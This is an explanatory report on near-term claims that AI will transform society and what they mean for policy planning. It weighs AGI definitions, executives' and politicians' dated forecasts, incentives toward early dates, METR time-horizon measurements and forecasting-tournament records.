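# Claims that AI will transform society within three to five years, and how they affect policy planning

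## What it means to say that AI will change society in three to five years

Politicians and technology executives often say that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform work, the economy or national security within three to five years. Some expect this sooner. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory Google DeepMind, now expects AI with human-level cognition within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Governments act on such predictions when they count on savings from AI in their budgets, approve power supply for data centres, rewrite school courses and draft laws for systems that do not exist yet. Whether that is sensible depends partly on whether the predictions come true, and many are too vague to check.

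The wider public may not share the enthusiasm of people who speak for governments and companies. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a review by the European think tank CFG, cites a 2024 Ipsos poll in 32 countries. In that poll, 66% of respondents expected AI to affect their lives dramatically within three to five years, but only 36% expected it to boost the economy.

Critics often respond with the word "hype", which is not much clearer. When CFG asked colleagues and experts what they meant by it, some meant overpriced start-ups, some meant firms that put an AI label on ordinary products, and others meant the predicted timelines. The word is most useful in a narrow sense, for a claim that goes further than the evidence behind it. Whether a claim is hype in this sense has to be tested case by case.

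### The event, the date and the odds

A dated claim is a public statement that AI will bring a specific change within a stated number of years. A complete claim gives an event, a date and a probability. When the date arrives, anyone can check whether the event has happened.

People who say AI will soon change society nearly always give a date, but they leave out a usable description of the event, the odds, or both. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, closed its October 2026 edition with nine predictions for the following twelve months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work. Benaich is more careful than most forecasters. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) notes that the report graded its own ten predictions from the year before (two right,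 five partly right, three wrong) and that it judges a prediction with several conditions on all of them. But the AGI prediction comes with no definition, so it can't be graded. In late 2027, an optimist and a sceptic will be able to look at the same model and disagree about whether the prediction came true, without either being wrong.

Benaich's "AGI 2027" doesn't give a probability. Even if everyone had agreed on a definition and 2027 passed without AGI, the forecast would have been poor if he had meant a 90% chance, but may have been reasonable if he had meant 20%. Strictly, one outcome can't refute a stated probability either. Checking a forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts, since about seven in ten of the events given a 70% chance should happen. The probability matters to a planner long before the due date, because a 20% chance is a reason for a contingency plan, while a 90%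 chance is a reason to change the main budget.

Leaving out a forecast's probabilities can also change the reported date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. The combined forecast for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A speaker who leaves out the percentages can cite the survey for either year.

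### AGI has several definitions, and each has its own date

"Change" and "transform" are vague words. CFG found authors using "transformative" for anything from the reorganisation of a few industries to a shift on the scale of the industrial revolution. "AGI" sounds more technical but is similarly vague. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, lists eight definitions in current use. One, from OpenAI's charter, requires AI to do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Another requires it to automate AI research. A third requires economic or social change as large as the industrial revolution, so laboratory results alone could not show that AGI had been achieved.

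Some people say that AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that it arrived when models mastered language, and made a similar case in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* contrasts Agüera y Arcas's view with that of Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

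In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measure it by adapting the test batteries that psychologists use on people. They score ten abilities, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced, scored 57%. The models did well on knowledge, but their totals were low largely because of deep gaps in abilities such as long-term memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the standard strictly and concludes that a model must match the adult across the whole range of abilities, so one with such gaps fails however strong it is elsewhere.

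The dates below show how much the definitions differ. Two of the dates come from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, and LEAP, a standing panel of experts and practised forecasters.

| What has to exist | Who gave the date | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Models that have mastered language and can take on open-ended tasks | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | already here |
| Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Hassabis, 2026 | about 2028 to 2029 |
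| A "general AI" that meets Metaculus's own criteria | Metaculus users, March 2026, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki | September 2032 |
| Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2047, at 50% |
| AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | LEAP panel, spring 2026 (Lee) | 2050, median |
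| Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2116, at 50% |

Differing definitions don't explain all of this spread. Different people gave these dates at different times, and AI has since passed some of the 2023 survey's milestones well ahead of the forecast. The cleanest comparison is between 2047 and 2116, since both come from the same survey. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two events should be close together, but the researchers surveyed put them 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, though some respondents may have ignored the instruction.

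Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. When the survey asked researchers when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, their aggregate answer was in 17 years. When it asked other researchers for the chance by given years, the aggregate forecast reached 50% in 34 years. This suggests that many experts have no settled date in mind, and that any date a minister quotes reflects the wording of the question as much as the experts' views.

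### Capability, adoption and economic effect

A precise claim about AI can still mislead if a listener confuses capability, adoption and economic effects. Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is the spread of a capability into regular use by firms, public bodies and households. An economic effect is a measurable change in output, productivity, employment or wages that AI has caused. Sarma and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction and observe that computer scientists usually forecast capability while economists forecast economic change. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" and a forecast of "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right.

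Suppose a minister announces in 2027 that AI will be able to process tax returns without human help "in three years", and in 2030 a system passes the test. The minister was right about capability, but tax offices still have to buy the system, connect it to their old records, settle who is liable for its mistakes, and retrain or release staff. Wide adoption takes until 2035, and statisticians cannot find the gain in the productivity figures until 2037. The measurable economic effect therefore comes ten years after the announcement rather than three. If the finance ministry had counted on saving £1 billion a year from 2030, it would be £7 billion short by 2037, not counting the cost of the software.

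The gap between the two dates is the adoption time plus the time for effects to show, and nobody knows how long those will be for AI. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also give reasons why AI might move faster: software reaches users over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough system might help with its own installation. User numbers are weak evidence of economic effect, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user. The researchers disclose that language models did most of the drafting of their study, which they then checked.

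The opposite error is also possible. In the same example, a security agency that hears an economist say "ten years" and plans for 2037 would be seven years late, because a system that can break into computer networks is dangerous from the first time someone uses it. Sarma and colleagues therefore tie safety and security measures to capability, and labour and education policy to the economic evidence.

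Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, distinguished early on between what machines would be able to do and what work people would still do, but later quotation has mostly lost this distinction. His prediction that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" is usually dated to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources, dates it to 1960 and prints the surrounding passage. In it, Simon says that the prediction holds "technologically" and that people will keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. He was still wrong about the machines, but he was not forecasting an economy without workers. The other famous prediction, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is disputed. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, quotes Minsky as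 promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Two histories of AI report that Minsky denied the quotation in writing soon afterwards, and in an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the written denial, but he lists plain errors elsewhere in the article, which gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, still lists the line as Minsky's failed forecast and doesn't mention the denial. Other predictions from the period were also optimistic, and Minsky himself wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Not everyone in the field agreed. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years and 42% thought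 they would take more than fifty.

### Three to five years beside the length of a policy

For a long time, forecasts usually gave dates beyond the period that politicians plan for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 AI predictions from before 2015, in which a date 15 to 25 years ahead was clearly the most common. A date three to five years ahead falls within the period covered by decisions that governments are already making. How it affects each decision depends on the lead time, which is the time between deciding on a policy and its taking effect.

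Annual budgets are the easiest plans to adapt to such a forecast, because a government writes three to five of them before the predicted date and can correct each one in the next. A multi-year spending review covers about the same period as the forecast. Britain's 2025 review fixed day-to-day budgets up to spring 2029 and investment budgets up to spring 2030. Physical works often take longer than the forecast period. A large grid connection can take from a couple of years to more than ten where the queue is long, and the British nuclear power station Hinkley Point C, which got its final go-ahead in 2016, had not supplied any electricity ten years later. Education takes longer still. A child who started school in 2026 will leave in about 2040. A student who entered a British medical school that autumn needs a five-year degree, two years of foundation training and at least three more years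 of training to become a general practitioner, and so will qualify as one in 2036 at the earliest.

A finance ministry can wait for some evidence before it commits much money. A grid operator or a medical school often can't, because the new capacity or doctors would then arrive years late. Beliefs about timing also change what people recommend. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

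Three to five years is also about one term of office. An American president serves four years, and a British parliament lasts at most five. A twenty-year forecast puts little pressure on a minister who expects to hold the job for three, and a one-year forecast is short enough to wait out. A three-to-five-year forecast makes waiting look negligent, but the government has to decide before anyone can check the claim. A government that takes office in 2027 and hears that AI will do a third of its clerical work "within four years" will write its spending plan in 2028. The four years end in 2031, close to the next election or just after it. By then the department will have signed the contracts and let the clerks go, and a different minister may have to answer for the result.

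## Who makes the claims, and why the dates are short

Many of the best-known dates come from a few people who run or founded AI companies. The public often hears bolder versions of their claims, so it helps to start with their original statements.

### The claims and their wording

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, gave two slightly different dates in one interview in April 2024. He said AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, 2024). In another answer, he said AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024). He made the forecast on the condition that the supply of electricity and hardware kept up (The Irish Times, 2024).

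On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, compares this with Musk's earlier statement and calls it the old prediction with the date quietly pushed back. He is right that the date moved by two years, but the claim changed too. The first compared AI with any one person, while the second covers every digital task and leaves out physical work. The second also drops the words "my guess" and "probably". By late September Musk was saying the end of 2027 or 2028, according to Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. Musk made a separate claim to *The Economist* in July 2026, that AI may exceed the sum of all human intelligence in about five years (InfoQuest's *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน!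 AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026) gives the wording in Thai).

In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI" and that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, "may" join the workforce that year (Altman, 2025). The post gives no date for AGI, but that month he told Bloomberg that it would "probably get developed during this president's term" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2025), which ends in January 2029. In the same interview, though, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*, 2025). Later that year he told the newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that could do things people can't (Fortune, 2025).

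The most famous claim about jobs comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports him as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The article paraphrases him, and its wording leaves unclear whether the timeframe covers the job losses or only the unemployment rate. The article also says that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and others expect mid-level coders to be unnecessary soon, perhaps in 2025. However, it quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta and other companies would "probably" have an AI in 2025 that could work as a "sort of mid-level engineer". He expected this to reduce the need for human engineers eventually, but gave no year.

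Among politicians, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave one of the shortest dates. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) recalled that when the European Union negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year". She gave the speech on 20 May 2025, so the deadline is the end of 2026, though "approach" sets no clear threshold. Steve Bannon, an official in Donald Trump's first term, gave a date for a political event instead, telling Axios that AI job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

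Hassabis made his forecast of two to three years in October 2026. A month later Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

| Speaker | Said in | What is to happen | Due | Stated certainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | around the end of 2025 | "probably" | Morris |
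| Zuckerberg | January 2025 | AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | end of 2025 | "probably" | Axios |
| Altman | January 2025 | First AI agents join the workforce and materially change companies' output | end of 2025 | "may" | Altman |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI | January 2029 | "probably" | VentureBeat |
| Von der Leyen | May 2025 | AI approaches human reasoning | end of 2026 | "we expect" | von der Leyen |
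| Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment at 10–20% | between May 2026 and May 2030 | "could" | Axios |
| Bannon | May 2025 | AI job losses a major issue in a presidential campaign | November 2028 | none given | Axios |
| Altman | 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | 2030 | "very surprised" if not | Fortune |
| Musk | July 2026 | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | about mid-2031 | may | InfoQuest |
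| Musk | August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | end of 2027 | "will" | Marcus |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 | expects | Kanchwala |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | end of 2027 | 65% | Digg |

Of these speakers, only Legg gave a numerical probability. The others used words such as "probably", which one listener may take to mean 55% and another 90%.

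### Investors, staff and rivals

Several pressures favour an early date, and they can affect honest speakers as well as dishonest ones. The most obvious is money. An investor who wants a return of 30% a year should pay about £45 million today for a payoff of £100 million in three years, but only about £7 million for the same payoff in ten. A founder who expects the payoff in three years can therefore raise about six times as much as an equally sincere founder who expects it in ten. The first founder is more likely to end up running a large company and giving interviews, even if neither has exaggerated.

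AI companies need a great deal of investment, and short forecasts may help them raise it. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI had no idea at the start that it would need "such a crazy amount of capital", and in April 2025 the company raised up to $40 billion in one round. Short forecasts may also help attract public money. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for a programme expected to cost more than €1 billion. A fifty-year forecast would have been harder to fund, though this doesn't prove that the ten-year date won the grant.

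The evidence on recruiting is more mixed. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman says that OpenAI's pitch to early staff was "just come build AGI", and that it worked because almost nobody else dared to say it. But the date in that pitch was distant. In The Singju Post's transcript *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT's Origins, and Building AI Hardware* (2025), he describes its appeal to the 1% of people who thought superintelligence might come "in 10 or 20 years". An ambitious goal was enough while OpenAI was nearly alone in having it. Now that several laboratories offer the same goal, a nearer date may be one way to stand out. Recruiting also affects the forecasts executives hear, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to join a company trying to build it. A chief executive who asks the staff for their dates will therefore get earlier answers than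 a survey of the whole field would give.

Competition discourages AI laboratories from giving late dates. If one laboratory says 2028 and another says 2035, investors and customers may conclude that the second is seven years behind, when it may only be more cautious. Companies that buy AI face similar pressure. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) describes executives who replace staff early to lead a race "they believe they're competing in", and who will regret the disruption if they turn out to be wrong.

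Governments have raced before against rivals whose threat was exaggerated. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers with some ability to reason. In response, American companies set up a joint research consortium, and the US Defense Department began a large programme. When the Japanese project closed in 1992 without meeting its main aims, its director said that outsiders had exaggerated its goals from the beginning. Some American scientists said privately that colleagues had overstated the threat to get more government support.

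### Terms of office and headlines

A change expected within three to five years gives a minister something to announce before the next election, and a company that wants the government's attention can tie its forecasts to the same election cycle. Altman predicted AGI within the coming presidential term, which made it a matter for the incoming administration.

Von der Leyen used her date to argue for a looser budget. She complained that the EU commits 90% of its budget from the start, and said nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle. Her argument holds as long as expectations have changed a lot since the last negotiation, even if AI doesn't approach human reasoning in 2026. But moving the date from 2050 to "next year" makes the point much more forcefully than moving it to 2040 would, so a speechwriter has a reason to choose the earliest date that anyone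 credible will support.

The press then selects again. If twenty well-informed people give honest dates between 2027 and 2060, the press is more likely to report the 2027 date than the 2043 one, so readers will see an early date even if the twenty are unbiased as a group. The press also selects within a single interview. Musk's April 2024 interview included both "next year" and "within two years", but the HeraldLIVE and Morris headlines both used "next year".

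Some reports change the claim itself. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) attributes a date for AGI to Altman's blog post, which doesn't give one. It seems to have combined the post's sentence about knowing how to build AGI with its sentence about agents in 2025. It also treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although the post presents superintelligence as the next aim after AGI. Ingham's *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (2026) reduces Musk's July 2026 remark about the sum of all human intelligence to one about "human intelligence", and changes his "may" to "will". A reader who compared that headline with the ones from 2024 would think Musk had moved his forecast date from 2025 to 2031, when he was talking about a different and much larger event.

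News coverage sometimes softens a prediction instead. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) keeps Musk's "anything digital" in its headline but narrows it to "nearly all digital work categories" in the summary. Marcus complains mainly about what reporters leave out. He says political reporters routinely ask about a speaker's record and motives, while most technology reporters just pass the prediction on.

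### The most likely year and the median

A statistical mistake can also make a predicted date earlier. Forecasts of a new technology are usually skewed. The event can't happen before today, so it can come at most a year or two earlier than expected, but it can come decades later. In a forecast skewed this way, the most likely year is earlier than the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The invented forecast below shows the difference.

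| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 9% | 47% |
| 2031 | 7% | 54% |
| 2032–2035 | 19% | 73% |
| 2036–2050 | 20% | 93% |
| After 2050, or never | 7% | 100% |

A forecaster can correctly call 2028 the most likely year, because no other single year has a higher chance. But the chance that the event happens by the end of 2028 is only 26%. The cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2031, the median year. If a minister hears "most likely 2028" and tells the cabinet "probably by 2028", the minister is presenting a 26% chance as better than even, and the cabinet will plan for a date three years before the median.

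*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, took its title from the year they then thought most likely. Their median dates were later, but many readers read the title as their prediction. Kokotajlo's group now updates its forecasts every quarter and gives a date for a more specific event, which Lee describes as AI that can take over the coding in an AI laboratory.

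### The case that movable dates suit the people who give them

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that short dates are part of a larger pattern he calls "deep hype". Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at an undefined point in the future, so nobody can check the promise now. Ordinary hype surrounds a product, lasts a short time and ends in disappointment when the product falls short. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep deep hype going, including what AGI means, what it will be for, and when it will come.

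Promoters describe AGI as near, which supports urgent investment and light regulation. They also describe it as uncertain and possibly decades away, so that nobody can hold them to account when a date passes. Investors then stay interested despite each delay. Belsunces Gonçalves says that dates often shift with funding cycles and competition between companies.

He doesn't test that last point, since the paper is theoretical and doesn't compare any series of predicted dates with funding rounds. His examples of shifting dates come mostly from different people talking about different events. They include Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, Altman's 2024 remark that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and Hassabis's 2025 statement that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. These examples show that AI leaders disagree, which is different from one speaker moving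 a date when it suits him.

Comparing each speaker's forecasts over time gives a more mixed picture. Musk's fit the theory well. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably exceed all humans combined within five years, and in July 2026 he again said about five years, so his date slipped by the full 27 months between the two statements. Hassabis has moved his date earlier, from 2030 to 2028 or 2029. Legg has kept to 2028, give or take a few months, for fifteen years. Several claims in the table also have a fixed due date, which someone trying to avoid being checked would be unlikely to choose.

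Critics made an earlier version of this argument in 2019, when AGI within ten years was a bolder forecast than it is now. They too said that near dates attract money, and they added two points about debate within the field. Some forecasters kept their reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner, so outsiders could not check those reasons. Researchers also tended to tell critics of current methods to propose something better or keep quiet. This protected optimistic forecasts from valid objections, because a critic can be right about a method's flaw without having a replacement for it. The critics thought that most forecasters were sincere but were persuading themselves of claims they benefited from believing.

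Others objected at the time that incentives also push the other way. Many AI researchers remembered how funding had collapsed after earlier big promises, and preferred to sound cautious. Some of the people predicting the earliest dates worked for nonprofits and had no product to sell, although a think tank can also gain when a technology looks urgent and dangerous. Unless someone measures which bias is larger, these motives can be used to argue for bias in either direction. The 2019 critics also thought the technical case for early AGI was weak, but this part of their argument has held up poorly.

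### What the executives can say in reply

AI executives see results before the public does. Altman gave the Bloomberg interview before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, as VentureBeat points out, so he had probably seen unpublished results when he placed AGI within the presidential term. Such access is a good reason to listen to laboratory heads on what the next model will do. It is a weaker reason to trust their predictions about insurers and tax offices in five years, because seeing an unreleased model doesn't help them judge how quickly those organisations will reorganise.

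Some warnings that seem to go against the speaker's interest can also serve it. Amodei told Axios that people in his position have a duty to be honest about what is coming. He suggested a tax of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model, which he said was "obviously" not in his economic interest. He tells critics who say he is hyping his product to ask what happens if the warning is right. Axios notes that he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's new models. His warning may well be sincere, but the damage to his image is weak evidence of that, because saying that AI could soon do half of all entry-level office work frightens workers but also helps sell the product to employers. Fortune (2026) reports that his framing has since shifted.

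A claim can be true even when the person making it stands to gain from it. A builder who wants a contract has a reason to promise an early finish, but also knows more about the job than anyone else. A sensible client uses the estimate but adds some time, and asks what the builder will pay if the work is late. AI executives rarely accept such a penalty. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet on each of the two forecasts and got no response to either.

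How much time to add to a forecast depends on the speakers' record. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found company leaders too optimistic, but "only a little". Someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. That range allows up to three times as long as they said, and it comes from short forecasts of capability. No one has shown that the same factor applies to claims about jobs, but if it did, a five-year claim would mean five to 15 years.

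## How fast AI capabilities have arrived compared with the forecasts

Todd's conclusion that company leaders were only a little too early can be right even though Musk missed his date for AI smarter than any human, because the two involve different claims, judged in different ways. A measure of capability that doesn't depend on anyone's definition of AGI makes it easier to compare forecasts with progress. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and it expresses what a model can do as a length of time.

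### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the average time taken by those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

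In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a time horizon of eight hours and b equal to 1 would succeed on 50% of eight-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A user who needed 99% reliability could only give it tasks shorter than five minutes. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, because measuring that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

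The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. When METR tested GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

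### A tenfold rise in one budget year

In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

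If the length of task that AI models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a budget year. If that trend held, a model that could do a 27-hour task when a finance ministry set its budget would have a successor that could do a 270-hour task by the end of the year. In eight-hour working days, that is an increase from a little over three days to about 34. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, which METR measured over 2019 to 2025, task length would grow only 3.3 times, to about 89 hours.

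The projections from the two rates differ much more over a three-year spending review. The slower rate gives a task horizon of about half a working year, and the faster rate gives about 15 working years. No one has tasks of that length to test a model on, and a trend measured over less than two years is weak evidence about the third year from now.

The measured rate also depends on which tasks are used. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend since 2023. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were mostly the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take them eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

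Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The human times in the November 2026 set are therefore also mostly estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The "27 hours" figure has a wide margin of error, but the trend is clearly upward. Even if the true figure were ten hours, it would be ten times the March 2025 level.

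### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that can mark the result, which most jobs lack. The human times also come from people new to the task, so a 27-hour horizon compares a model with a contractor on the first day rather than an employee who knows the organisation. METR cites both as reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. It also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

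In November METR added some tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that the best model's test designs were "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model's had been clearly below it. METR has too few of these tasks to say how fast models are improving at them.

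Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers an explanation for the difference. The research group found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, so laboratories can train models by rewarding correct answers. Laboratories have also deliberately focused on improving models in these fields. Progress may have been slower where answers are hard to check.

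Results from inside the laboratories are also more modest than the time horizons suggest. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

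Naam (2026) gives the largest estimate of the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that, at 80% success, forecasts based on METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on its own staff's tasks (about 16 minutes) and 41 times as long as Google's (about nine minutes).

Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam uses a separate index of AI capability to estimate a leading horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. METR's tests two months later gave up to 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% one. Some of the tasks staff gave to agents may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But even a tenfold gap would matter to a department that planned its staffing from METR's chart.

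### What forecasters expected in 2022

Forecasts are easiest to test when people wrote them down, with probabilities, before the event. From June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war, and superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Participants gave probabilities, debated with one another and could revise their answers. The institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments.

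By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the shorter-term questions were known. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute compared what happened with the probabilities they had given it:

| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
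|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four errors are close to a single mistake, since anyone who underestimated the general improvement in language models would have made all of them. Still, forecasters with excellent records on world politics gave the Olympiad result about a 1 in 43 chance. Their skill didn't carry over to a technology that was improving exponentially.

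### The expert panel and its scenarios

In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years. Each month the institute collects forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies.

The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In its first surveys, only 23% of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2030. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems which each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put that chance at 30% or less. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI-generated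 solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's measure by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks into the survey, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, close to the median forecast for the end of December.

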